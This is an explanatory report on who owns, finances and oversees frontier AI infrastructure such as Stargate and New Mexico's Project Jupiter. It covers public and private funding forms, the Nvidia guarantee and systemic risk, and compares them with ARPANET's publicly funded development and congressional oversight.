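# Accountability and market power in privately funded AI infrastructure

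## Who builds, owns and pays for frontier AI infrastructure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Training and running them takes large amounts of compute, meaning processing capacity, mainly on specialised chips. AI infrastructure supplies this compute. It includes the chips, the data centres that house them, their electricity supply, and the cloud services through which companies rent computing to one another. A few private companies finance and run most of this infrastructure. By contrast, an agency of the US Defense Department paid for and directed ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Whether that difference weakens public control over AI, or gives a few firms too much power, depends first on who owns the infrastructure, and one company rarely owns everything at a single site.

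### From chips to models

The industry has roughly four layers, each selling to the next, and the first is chips. Nvidia is the main designer of AI chips. Its competitors include AMD and Broadcom, and Google designs its own chips, called TPUs.

The chips go into data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company statements, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The industry measures these sites by the electricity they draw. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment (the "IT power"), not counting cooling and lighting. Some technology companies build their own data centres, while others lease them from developers such as Crusoe, Vantage and STACK Infrastructure,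 which raise the money from banks and investment funds.

A cloud provider fills data centres with computers and rents them out over the network. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle do this on a large scale. Their customers include ordinary businesses and the companies in the top layer, which train frontier models. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

Google works in all four layers. OpenAI mostly pays others for the lower three. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* reports that OpenAI has pledged $300 billion to buy infrastructure from Oracle, and that Oracle buys the chips.

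### Stargate, January 2025 to November 2026

On 21 January 2025 President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank joined him at the White House. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever* that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm in the United Arab Emirates, were to provide the first $100 billion. Goldman contrasted the venture with the Manhattan Project, which the US government paid for.

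The ownership terms became known through press reports. The Information reported that OpenAI and SoftBank each committed $19 billion for a 40% stake, and that Oracle and MGX put in smaller sums. Those commitments left about half of the first $100 billion to come from outside partners and lenders. Altman said SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and the Financial Times reported that the finished capacity would serve only OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI, said the backers did not have the money, which Altman denied.

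In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Stargate joint venture had not started and had raised none of the $500 billion. It blamed market uncertainty, American trade policy and doubts about the value of AI hardware. Yet the first building was nearly finished at the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, where crews had begun clearing land in May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event. The name "Stargate" refers both to the joint venture and to capacity that other companies build for OpenAI, as at Abilene. A separate venture of Blue Owl Capital, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure borrowed $7.1 billion for Abilene's second phase, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*, and leases the campus to Oracle.

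In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more sites, bringing planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*). A site in Michigan followed. By April 2026 all seven American locations showed active development, but only Abilene was operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put their combined planned capacity at over 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand. Five developers were working on six of the sites: Crusoe in Abilene, Vantage in Wisconsin and in Shackelford County, Texas, STACK in New Mexico, Related Digital in Michigan, and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy in Milam County, Texas. The seventh, in Ohio, is mainly a server factory that SoftBank runs with the manufacturer Foxconn.

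OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 gigawatts and moved the additional capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent site. A proposed Stargate campus in Argentina had not got beyond a letter of intent by May 2026.

The largest deals of 2026 are commitments for the next decade. In July, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) described a planned 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia. In August, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a far bigger campus in Ohio, with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, which SB Energy will own and operate. The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should come online in 2028, and construction runs through 2032. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an unusual guarantee from Nvidia, whose chips will fill the site. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25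 gigawatts with its own credit and has reportedly agreed to compensate SB Energy for up to $105 billion in lost value if OpenAI abandons the lease, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell.

Only a small part of the planned $500 billion of infrastructure is running. In September 2026 Oracle said that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that all eight were operating by 1 November, with 824 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. That cost is about 6% of the $500 billion, though the comparison leaves out money already spent on unfinished sites. Borrowing is well ahead of completed construction. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* reports that Oracle's partners have raised $72 billion of debt for sites in Michigan, Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico. The bond investor PIMCO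 bought about $10 billion of a $14 billion issue for the Michigan site.

### Who owns Stargate New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how widely ownership can spread. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). Oracle is the tenant of the buildings, as its senior vice president Pitcock (2026) confirmed in *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico*, and Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* puts the lease at 18 years. STACK is building the campus with BorderPlex Digital Assets, a firm based in Austin, Texas. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital, also an investor in Abilene, owns STACK.

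The land and buildings are a stranger case, because under the deal the county takes formal title to them. The mechanism is an industrial revenue bond, which New Mexico's local governments use to give companies tax relief. Doña Ana County (2025) set out the steps in a resolution that August:

1. The companies transfer the project to the county, which issues up to $165 billion in bonds to acquire it.
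2. An affiliate or parent of the same companies buys the bonds. No outside investor may.
3. The county leases the project back to the companies, whose rent covers the payments on the bonds. The rent therefore goes to their own affiliate.
4. When the bonds mature, after 30 years at most, the companies take the property back.

During that time the county owns the project on paper, so the project pays no ordinary property tax. The $165 billion is the companies' figure for total investment. A lawyer on the deal stressed in Accounting Today's *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt* that the county neither lends nor owes the money. The signed contract for the power plant, Doña Ana County's *Bond Purchase Agreement* (2025), lets the parties offset what they owe each other and pay only the difference, so little cash needs to change hands.

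Each part of the site has its own company, registered in Delaware under a name that shows no connection to Oracle or OpenAI.

| Part of the site | Company leasing it from the county | Planned bonds | Better-known firms involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant and batteries | Yucca Growth Infrastructure | $15 billion | Bloom Energy supplies the fuel cells |
| Four data centre buildings | Red Chiles A, B, C and D | $25 billion | STACK builds them |
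| Chips and other equipment | Green Chile Ventures | $125 billion | Oracle, most likely |

The last entry is an inference. Doña Ana County's draft *Lease Agreement* (2025) for the buildings names the Red Chiles companies as landlords and Green Chile Ventures as their tenant, and Oracle calls itself the tenant. If the inference is right, Oracle owns the chips in the commercial sense, while the county would hold formal title to the equipment the bonds cover.

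The debt that matters is the roughly $18 billion that about 20 banks are lending for construction, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Goldman Sachs, BNP Paribas and two Japanese banks lead the group. The draft lease allows lenders to take mortgages over the property. It also commits the companies to invest $50 billion by October 2030, while the total of $165 billion by 2055 is only what they anticipate. The campus had no working computers at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI expects it to have cost about $66 billion by the end of 2028.

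### What the largest builders spend

The established technology companies together spend more in a year than Stargate's whole budget. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and machines, at the four biggest spenders. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's figure for the quarter.

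| Company | Spent, July to September 2026 | Company forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four had spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year. The rest of the annual figure is a forecast, though a fairly safe one with only one quarter left. The full-year total would be nearly three times that of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

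The companies' commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease things in future years, are now larger than their spending. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese financial news site, puts the total for these four companies and Oracle above $3 trillion. Its figure for Alphabet, over $1 trillion, agrees with what the company reported, but the total is best treated as a rough estimate.

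Capital expenditure can overstate or understate a company's AI infrastructure. It includes spending on other things. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. It can also miss data centres that a company uses but doesn't own. Meta holds only a 20% share of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will pay rent on them once they open. OpenAI, which leases nearly everything, is not in the table.

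For years these companies could pay for construction out of profits from their other businesses, but that is becoming harder. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

### Accountability, safeguards and market power

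Private funding has one clear advantage for the public, because investors and lenders take the first losses if demand for AI falls short of expectations. STACK has said that Project Jupiter carries no risk to taxpayers. But the same arrangements raise three questions.

An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In New Mexico, the developers of Project Jupiter required nondisclosure agreements and warned that they would go elsewhere if the county delayed, as Haussamen (2025) reported in *Project Jupiter bond agreements are still changing*. Commissioners approved the bonds four to one on 19 September 2025, when many of the documents were still drafts. Four days later, OpenAI named the county as a Stargate site. The draft lease made Green Chile Ventures solely responsible for making payments in lieu of tax and filing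 annual reports, and released the landlord companies and their lenders from these duties.

The county won some safeguards for the site's neighbours. The developers' promises to cap water use and cool the site with a closed loop were moved from the draft leases into a memorandum that did not appear to be binding, but the commission's chair later produced a new agreement that made many of the promises binding. These safeguards do not govern what OpenAI trains on the chips, or how it tests and releases the resulting models.

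Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing enough customers to make it unprofitable. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Goldman that funding on Stargate's scale concentrates power in the hands of the wealthiest and shuts out the public and independent researchers. The spending figures give some support to his concern, since few companies could match them. But they don't settle the question, because the four big spenders also compete with one another, and a company that has committed $1 trillion to data centres badly needs customers to fill them.

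## What counts as public funding

Doña Ana County is due to hold formal title to Project Jupiter, the government of Abu Dhabi owns one of Stargate's founding investors, and part of OpenAI's planned Ohio campus lies on federal land. Governments are involved in these projects, so calling them private needs some care.

Direct public funding is money that a government appropriates (authorises by law) and pays to a project through a grant, a contract or its own budget. A legislature has therefore voted on it, at least as one line in an agency's budget. Indirect public support is help other than a payment, such as tax relief or a loan guarantee. The distinction matters because an agency that pays for a project can specify the work, demand reports and stop paying, whereas a company that claims a tax exemption usually only has to show that it qualifies.

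### Forms of support

Taxpayers bear the whole cost of a grant from the start. The legislature votes on the money, and the agency attaches conditions, typically on what the recipient builds, what it reports and who may inspect its accounts.

Government purchases are harder to classify because they also take the form of contracts. The classification depends on what the government is buying. If an agency hires a company to build a network or a data centre, it funds that project directly. If it buys subscriptions to a chatbot that anyone can buy, it is one customer among many and has influence only over the service it pays for. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes. That is direct public funding for the prototypes but not for OpenAI's data centres, and the contract's maximum value is less than 1% of the estimated cost of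 the Abilene campus.

A loan guarantee costs the public nothing unless the borrower defaults, which makes it look cheaper than it is. If a government guarantees a $10 billion loan with a 5% chance of default, and expects to recover 60% of the money after a default, its expected loss is 5% of the remaining $4 billion, or $200 million. The borrower benefits immediately, saving $300 million a year if the guarantee cuts its interest rate from 9% to 6%. Since 1990, US law has required federal agencies to budget in advance for the estimated cost of a guarantee, though not for the full amount at risk. Congress normally votes on that estimate, and in some programmes the borrower covers it through a fee. The agency can also demand collateral and restrict how the borrower uses the money.

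When a government buys shares, taxpayers pay up front and then share in the profits or losses. Shares can come with voting rights and board seats, but a government may give these up, as the US government largely did when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Officials can sometimes buy shares under existing powers, without a new vote by the legislature.

The expectation of a rescue is different, because the government has promised nothing. If lenders believe it would step in anyway, their belief can lower a company's borrowing costs in the same way as a formal guarantee, but without a legislative vote or any conditions. If the company then needs a rescue, the legislature may have to decide within days, and taxpayers bear the cost if it goes ahead.

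### Tax relief for data centres

Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption is valuable because chips make up much of a site's cost and companies replace them every few years. A state with a 6% sales tax gives up $6 billion on every $100 billion of chips. For scale, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* forecasts that each generation of the company's systems in the first phase of the Ohio campus will bring in $150–200 billion in revenue, with several upgrades over 20 years.

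Official estimates show how fast the cost can grow. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and its legislature's audit commission valued the state's exemption at $928 million in fiscal 2023. In Texas, the comptroller first projected that the exemption would cost $130 million in fiscal 2025, then raised the figure to $1 billion within two years. Texas legislators had passed the exemption without a cap, so the projected cost rose without another vote when companies built more than the state expected.

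Whether the exemption is public money depends partly on what would have happened without it. The exemption leaves the state with the same budget as collecting the tax and paying it back as a grant, which is a good reason to count it as support. But without the exemption, a company might have built elsewhere, leaving the state nothing to tax. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. If that still held in 2023, charging the full tax would have raised closer to $90 million than $928 million.

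That calculation works for one state but not for the country. Much of the investment Virginia won would otherwise have gone to another state, so competing states can all lose revenue without adding much to national construction.

A sales-tax exemption is therefore indirect public support, and the official figures are an upper estimate of its cost. To qualify for Virginia's exemption, a company has generally had to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs at one and a half times the local average wage. A state can use such conditions to check whether it got the investment it wanted, but they give it no say over which models a company trains in the building.

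Project Jupiter's property-tax relief involved more public control than this, because county commissioners voted on that particular project and could bargain over its terms.

### MGX and the federal site in Ohio

The government of Abu Dhabi founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Because MGX is state-owned, its stake in the Stargate joint venture is government equity. The stake doesn't fit the definition of direct public funding, since MGX invests to earn a return and no legislature appropriated the money for Stargate. Some of the money MGX now manages isn't Abu Dhabi's, because it raised close to $50 billion from regional and global investors in June 2026.

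MGX's stake is also a minority one, because OpenAI and SoftBank together reportedly took 80% of the joint venture. Stargate is therefore mainly private, with a foreign state among its investors. The state's stake does not make Stargate more accountable to Americans, because MGX answers to the rulers of Abu Dhabi, a hereditary monarchy. If anything, it might give another government influence over infrastructure on American soil.

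The Ohio campus is a less clear case because the US government is supplying things that are hard to buy. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced a public-private partnership to develop a data centre at a former uranium enrichment plant (Newsday, 2026). The campus covers both private and federal land, according to Nvidia (2026).

Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026) reported in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* that the government also controls the campus's power supply, which Japan is funding under a trade deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the power, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site.

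OpenAI (2026) has promised to pay the energy and infrastructure costs specific to the project, and SoftBank and SB Energy are to invest at least $4.2 billion in the regional grid. But when several companies want the same site, being chosen is valuable even to a company that pays full price. Choosing a company is therefore indirect support in kind, and it gives officials bargaining power. The commitments the companies announced in August cover jobs, electricity bills and community funds, but not how OpenAI tests or releases its models.

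### The dispute over a federal guarantee

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a public event that the federal government might guarantee some of the financing for AI infrastructure. A guarantee lets a borrower pay less interest and borrow more for each dollar its owners put in. According to The Blaze, a conservative outlet, the interviewer asked whether Friar meant a "federal backstop for chip investment", and Friar replied "Exactly". Asked about talks with the White House on formalising the idea, Friar said only that officials regularly sought OpenAI's view of the industry.

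Friar retreated the same night, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. The word "backstop" had "muddied the point", Friar wrote, which was that industry and government both had a part in building industrial capacity. The next day Sam Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Altman added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, and that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

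The government also rejected a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and that others would replace any that failed, according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that officials speaking anonymously said a backstop was not under consideration.

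These denials did not rule out other kinds of federal help, some of which OpenAI had already requested. Senator Warren's office (2026) listed these requests in January. In March 2025, the company urged the White House science office to use tax credits, loans and other tools to support companies building AI infrastructure. In October, it asked the government to extend a semiconductor tax credit to more of the AI supply chain. Altman's statement ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, but it did not rule out tax credits, or loans to suppliers that would make those data centres cheaper. Since then, the clearest federal help for OpenAI has been land and access to power at the Ohio campus.

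Senator Elizabeth Warren described the requests as "privatizing profits and socializing losses". Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) objects mainly to public support without obligations. It argues that any AI infrastructure built with public backing should be open to all customers on fair terms, citing the land grants and loans that American railways received in the 19th century.

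A formal guarantee would at least have given officials a natural occasion to set such terms, because they would have had to agree a contract before lenders released any money. Rejecting the guarantee protected taxpayers from a known liability, but it could not stop lenders from hoping for a rescue.

### Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI found a private guarantor instead. In July 2026, Gardizy and colleagues reported that Nvidia was in talks to back roughly $250 billion of obligations for the Ohio campus. That figure excluded the chips, which could take the total above $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on the news. Hong's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) reported that the proposed guarantee was below $120 billion by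 mid-August and that the companies signed on 17 August with a cap of $105 billion.

The developer wanted a guarantor because OpenAI, an unprofitable private company, had no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia's backing lets SB Energy borrow more cheaply than it could on OpenAI's promise to pay rent. The guarantee takes effect in phases as data centres open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays. If OpenAI defaulted, SB Energy would have to try to relet the site and then to sell it, and Nvidia would owe only the remaining shortfall. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, adds that SB Energy must first seek a new tenant at the same price and that OpenAI must repay whatever Nvidia pays out.

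OpenAI's promise to repay would be worth little if the company were insolvent. Nvidia says the guarantee supports defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as the value of the property, so Dina also oversimplifies in describing it as covering the buildings rather than the rent.

The deal revived a worry about circular financing, in which a supplier gives money or credit to customers who then buy its products. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI has invested $500 million. SB Energy will lease the campus to OpenAI, which will use only Nvidia's chips in the first phase. If much of the industry's demand arises this way, chip sales will be a misleading measure of how much outside customers are willing to pay for AI.

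Nvidia denies that the arrangement is circular, arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease. That argument is fair if OpenAI pays from customer revenue, but weaker if the money comes from investors and lenders who rely on Nvidia's support. Rent begins when the first buildings open in 2028, so for now the argument rests on forecasts of OpenAI's revenue.

Nvidia is also encouraging others to lend. In August it joined six financial institutions in a plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. A month earlier, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had concluded that certain data centre debt falls outside a rule that makes sponsors keep part of the risk. According to Hong, this guidance makes it easier for Nvidia to bring in outside capital. It cost the Treasury nothing and needed no vote in Congress, but it affects who will bear the losses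 if the debt isn't repaid.

### Would a government have to step in?

Nvidia's guarantee is explicit, meaning that a contract states who pays, when and how much. An implicit guarantee has no contract and develops gradually:

1. Lenders come to believe that the government would not let a company fail.
2. They lend it more, or at lower interest, than its finances justify.
3. The company and its suppliers grow on the borrowed money.
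4. A failure would now hurt more banks, funds and workers, so a rescue becomes more likely and the lenders' belief more reasonable.

The standard American example is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned mortgage companies whose bonds carried no government guarantee. Investors treated the bonds as nearly safe anyway, and in 2008 they proved right. The Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into the companies. Bondholders were repaid, though shareholders lost almost everything.

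Lenders don't seem to have this kind of confidence in OpenAI. If they had firmly expected Washington to cover its debts, SB Energy would have needed Nvidia much less. The July reports and the August contract are therefore evidence of a private guarantee, and some evidence against a strong implicit public one.

The risk lies more with the industry as a whole. In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies.

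The Bank's warning supports the argument that a large enough failure would force a government rescue, though the Bank did not predict one. If officials can't tell which banks and funds are exposed, they may prefer funding a rescue to finding out through a collapse. Governments also treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make it harder to let a leading company's data centres shut down.

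The reply is that a company's infrastructure can survive its bankruptcy. Shareholders lose their money, lenders take the property, and a new owner runs the same chips at a lower cost. Sacks's point about competitors and Nvidia's claim that another tenant could take over the Ohio campus both support this. Many of the lenders, such as the bond investor PIMCO, have no depositors to protect, although banks have lent heavily too.

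This reply is persuasive if one company fails, but much less so if demand for AI falls generally, because other tenants would also be cutting back and the buildings would sell for little. Nvidia would then owe money on its guarantee just as its chip sales were falling. Even then, a government could protect the banks and let the AI companies fail. It might also have less money to spend, because rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks, according to the Bank of England. A rescue is therefore possible but far from certain, and it would more likely protect lenders than shareholders.

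The forms of support differ most in when the public gets a chance to set terms.

| Form of support | Who bears the cost | Does a legislature vote? | Public control it usually brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or construction contract | Taxpayers, from the start | Yes, through appropriations | Specifications, reports, audits, power to stop paying |
| Purchase of a service | Taxpayers, who receive the service | Yes, through agency budgets | Terms for that service only |
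| Tax relief | Other taxpayers, or users of public services | Usually once, when it passes the law | Investment and job targets |
| Loan guarantee | Taxpayers, if the borrower defaults | Usually, on the estimated cost | Fees, collateral, limits on use of the loan |
| Government equity | Taxpayers, who share gains and losses | Sometimes | Shareholder votes or board seats, unless given up |
| Public land or access to power | The public, if the price is too low | Often not for each project | Lease and supply terms |
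| Expected rescue | Taxpayers, if it happens | Not beforehand | None until the crisis |

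## How ARPANET was held to account

ARPANET is a useful case for studying how officials use the powers that come with direct public funding, because the defence agency that paid for the network also chose its builders and decided who could join. ARPANET connected its first computers in 1969 and closed in 1990.

### From Congress to the universities

The US Congress voted on the money only in very large sums. *Public Law 91-121* (1969) authorised $450.2 million for research by the Defense Agencies, the budget heading that covered the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), with no breakdown by project. ARPA itself spent just over $200 million a year in the early 1970s, and about fifty managers there each oversaw perhaps $4–5 million of research.

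The network began with an even looser decision. In February 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, asked the agency's director, Charles Herzfeld, to fund a network that would let researchers use one another's computers. Herzfeld moved $1 million from missile defence research to the project. Taylor then recruited Lawrence Roberts, a computer scientist at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to run it.

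According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA's programme managers had "considerable latitude" to define projects and pick the groups that carried them out. Most of the managers came from universities for two-year terms. But ARPA worked through contracts, which let an agency specify what it wants built and check whether it got it. The National Science Foundation instead gave individual researchers grants, which usually support a plan the researcher proposes.

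In July 1968 ARPA invited about 140 companies to bid for the small computers that would link each site's machines to the telephone lines. The request set measurable targets, such as an average time of under half a second for a short message to cross a fully loaded network. Bidders had to design a network of nineteen sites but quote a price for four. ARPA received twelve bids, according to Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981). The National Research Council's figure of more than 100 respondents probably counts companies that only received the request. Roberts led the evaluation, and in the week before Christmas ARPA chose Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The contract was worth about $1 million, according to an essay from the history centre RRCHNM, or roughly $9 million at today's prices.

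BBN wrote its history of the project for the agency that paid it, so the book is a better guide to procedure than to how well the project went. ARPA's computing office set policy and decided who would join, while BBN ran the network from day to day. The University of California, Los Angeles measured the network's performance, the Stanford Research Institute kept its records, and each site built its own connection. Separate military offices handled purchasing and, later, some technical monitoring.

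ARPA also intervened in the technical work. A group from the connected sites wrote the protocols, the shared rules that let different computers exchange data. In December 1969 Roberts rejected their first design because it could not carry electronic mail, and told them to "go back and get it right". Eight months later another ARPA manager ordered the group to drop some disputed features. The sites also had some power because they did the programming. They took years to adopt a revised protocol for remote log-ins, partly because they had not budgeted for a second version.

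This kind of control depended on a small circle of people. Robert Kahn moved from BBN to ARPA. Roberts left ARPA and became president of Telenet, a commercial network company whose financing BBN had arranged. He took that job years after the 1968 award, and there is no sign that the prospect of it influenced the award, but an auditor today would want to check whether it had.

In July 1975 ARPA handed the network to the Defense Communications Agency, which restricted it to government business and charged user organisations according to their equipment. In January 1983 the Defense Department moved the network to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses.

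### What public money secured

The public benefited most from ARPANET's openness. The network was unclassified, and a bibliography that ARPA commissioned in 1975 listed 561 documents about it. The technology was in the public domain, so companies could obtain the program listings and build similar networks. The group writing the protocols circulated its proposals as numbered "requests for comments", as internet engineers still do. By contrast, IBM and other companies were running large networks on proprietary designs by the mid-1980s.

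Public ownership was less deliberate. ARPA originally planned to pass management of the network to a common carrier, a company, such as a telephone operator, that offers its service to the public. Baran's *ARPANET Management Study*, written for the agency, also considered how ARPA could give up the parts it did not need for experiments. The network went to another military agency instead, and no private company took it over. The main American backbone of the later internet did pass to companies, but the internet as a whole has no single owner.

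Far fewer people benefited from the service itself. In July 1975, after almost six years, the network had 57 nodes, mainly at military sites, defence contractors and universities that did research for the government. A university that ARPA turned away had no right to a connection. Computer scientists at unconnected institutions found it harder to get technical information and to attract staff and students. The National Research Council reports that ARPA's researchers saw having a BBN machine as proof that they had joined the inner circle.

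ARPANET's openness was largely its managers' choice. Bolt Beranek and Newman credit the project's success partly to its freedom from the usual constraints: the work was unclassified, government contractors used the network free for years, and ARPA did not insist on complex access controls. Public funding gave the managers a good reason to share the results, since ARPA had no product to sell. But it did not guarantee openness, because the Defense Department also paid for a great deal of secret work.

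### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress could still impose conditions on the whole defence research budget, as it did in 1969, during the Vietnam War. Section 203 of the law that authorised the $450.2 million barred spending on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, although The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) credited it to Senator William Fulbright.

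In December 1969 the deputy secretary of defense ordered project managers to state in writing the military purpose of each project. The armed services and ARPA then reviewed their own work. In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, to check how they had conducted those reviews.

The results were uneven, as GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* shows. The Army, Navy and Air Force rejected 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects, while ARPA reviewed 403 projects and rejected none. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter. The Air Force gave up 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects and a whistling swan study meant to prevent collisions with aircraft.

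GAO found that ARPA had reviewed projects at fewer levels than the military services did and had read the law more broadly. The Defense Department had never defined "military function", and ARPA officials thought each project's description would make its military function obvious. Officials in the services told the auditors that almost any project could pass with the right wording. GAO listed fifteen ARPA projects in behavioural science, including one on how people used the ARPA network. It doubted the military relevance of some of them but did not single out the network project.

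ARPANET itself would probably have passed a stricter test, because one of its aims was to change how the whole Defense Department used computers. The law's more important effect was that ARPA now had to record the specific military relevance of every project, as its director told a House committee. Outside auditors could then examine those records, and they reported on them within about seven months of the law's passage.

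Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported that the Defense Department was also stopping projects funded from earlier budgets, which the amendment did not cover. In May 1970 the House voted to drop the restriction for the following year. Congress later settled for a looser test, still in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), under which a project needs only a "potential relationship" to military work. The defense secretary decides whether a project has one, so the department judges whether its own spending meets the condition.

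Congress can impose even a weak condition of this kind only through a budget it votes on. It does not vote on what OpenAI or Oracle spends, so it could not use the same method on Stargate.

### The 1975 surveillance allegations

In the late 1960s the Army collected files on American civilians who took part in protests. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, exposed the programme in 1970, and a Senate subcommittee under Sam Ervin investigated it. Lawrence Baskir of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote about the inquiry in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (1974). The Army said it had ordered the files destroyed.

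On 2 June 1975 Ford Rowan of NBC reported that copies had survived. *Surveillance Valley* (Levine, 2021) recounts that Rowan told viewers the military was using a new computer network to spy on Americans and share the information with the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The network was ARPANET. Rowan relied on unnamed sources and did not know who had ordered the copying.

The Defense Department denied that ARPANET had carried the files, and its officials repeated the denial when Senator John Tunney held hearings later that month. The hearings did not settle the matter, though it is well established that the Army had collected the files in NBC's story and that the NSA had access to the network. Gizmodo's *A History of Internet Spying, Part 2* points out that the NSA became a node in the mid-1970s and a sponsor in 1975, which meant that it helped pay for and administer the network.

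A connection shows only that files could have travelled over it, and no log or order made public since then has shown that they did. Clearing ARPANET would not have answered the more serious complaint either. The abuse was in collecting and keeping the files, which the Army could have sent to the CIA on magnetic tape instead.

The senators asked about the network almost six years after it started running, because a journalist had found sources. They had little to check, because ARPA had built the network without elaborate access procedures and the published traffic statistics covered how much data moved between sites but not what it contained. In December 1975 the *Washington Monthly* was still asking whether intelligence agencies could use ARPANET for domestic spying, in an article quoted in the R Street Institute's *Washington Monthly was warning about domestic digital surveillance…40 years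 ago*.

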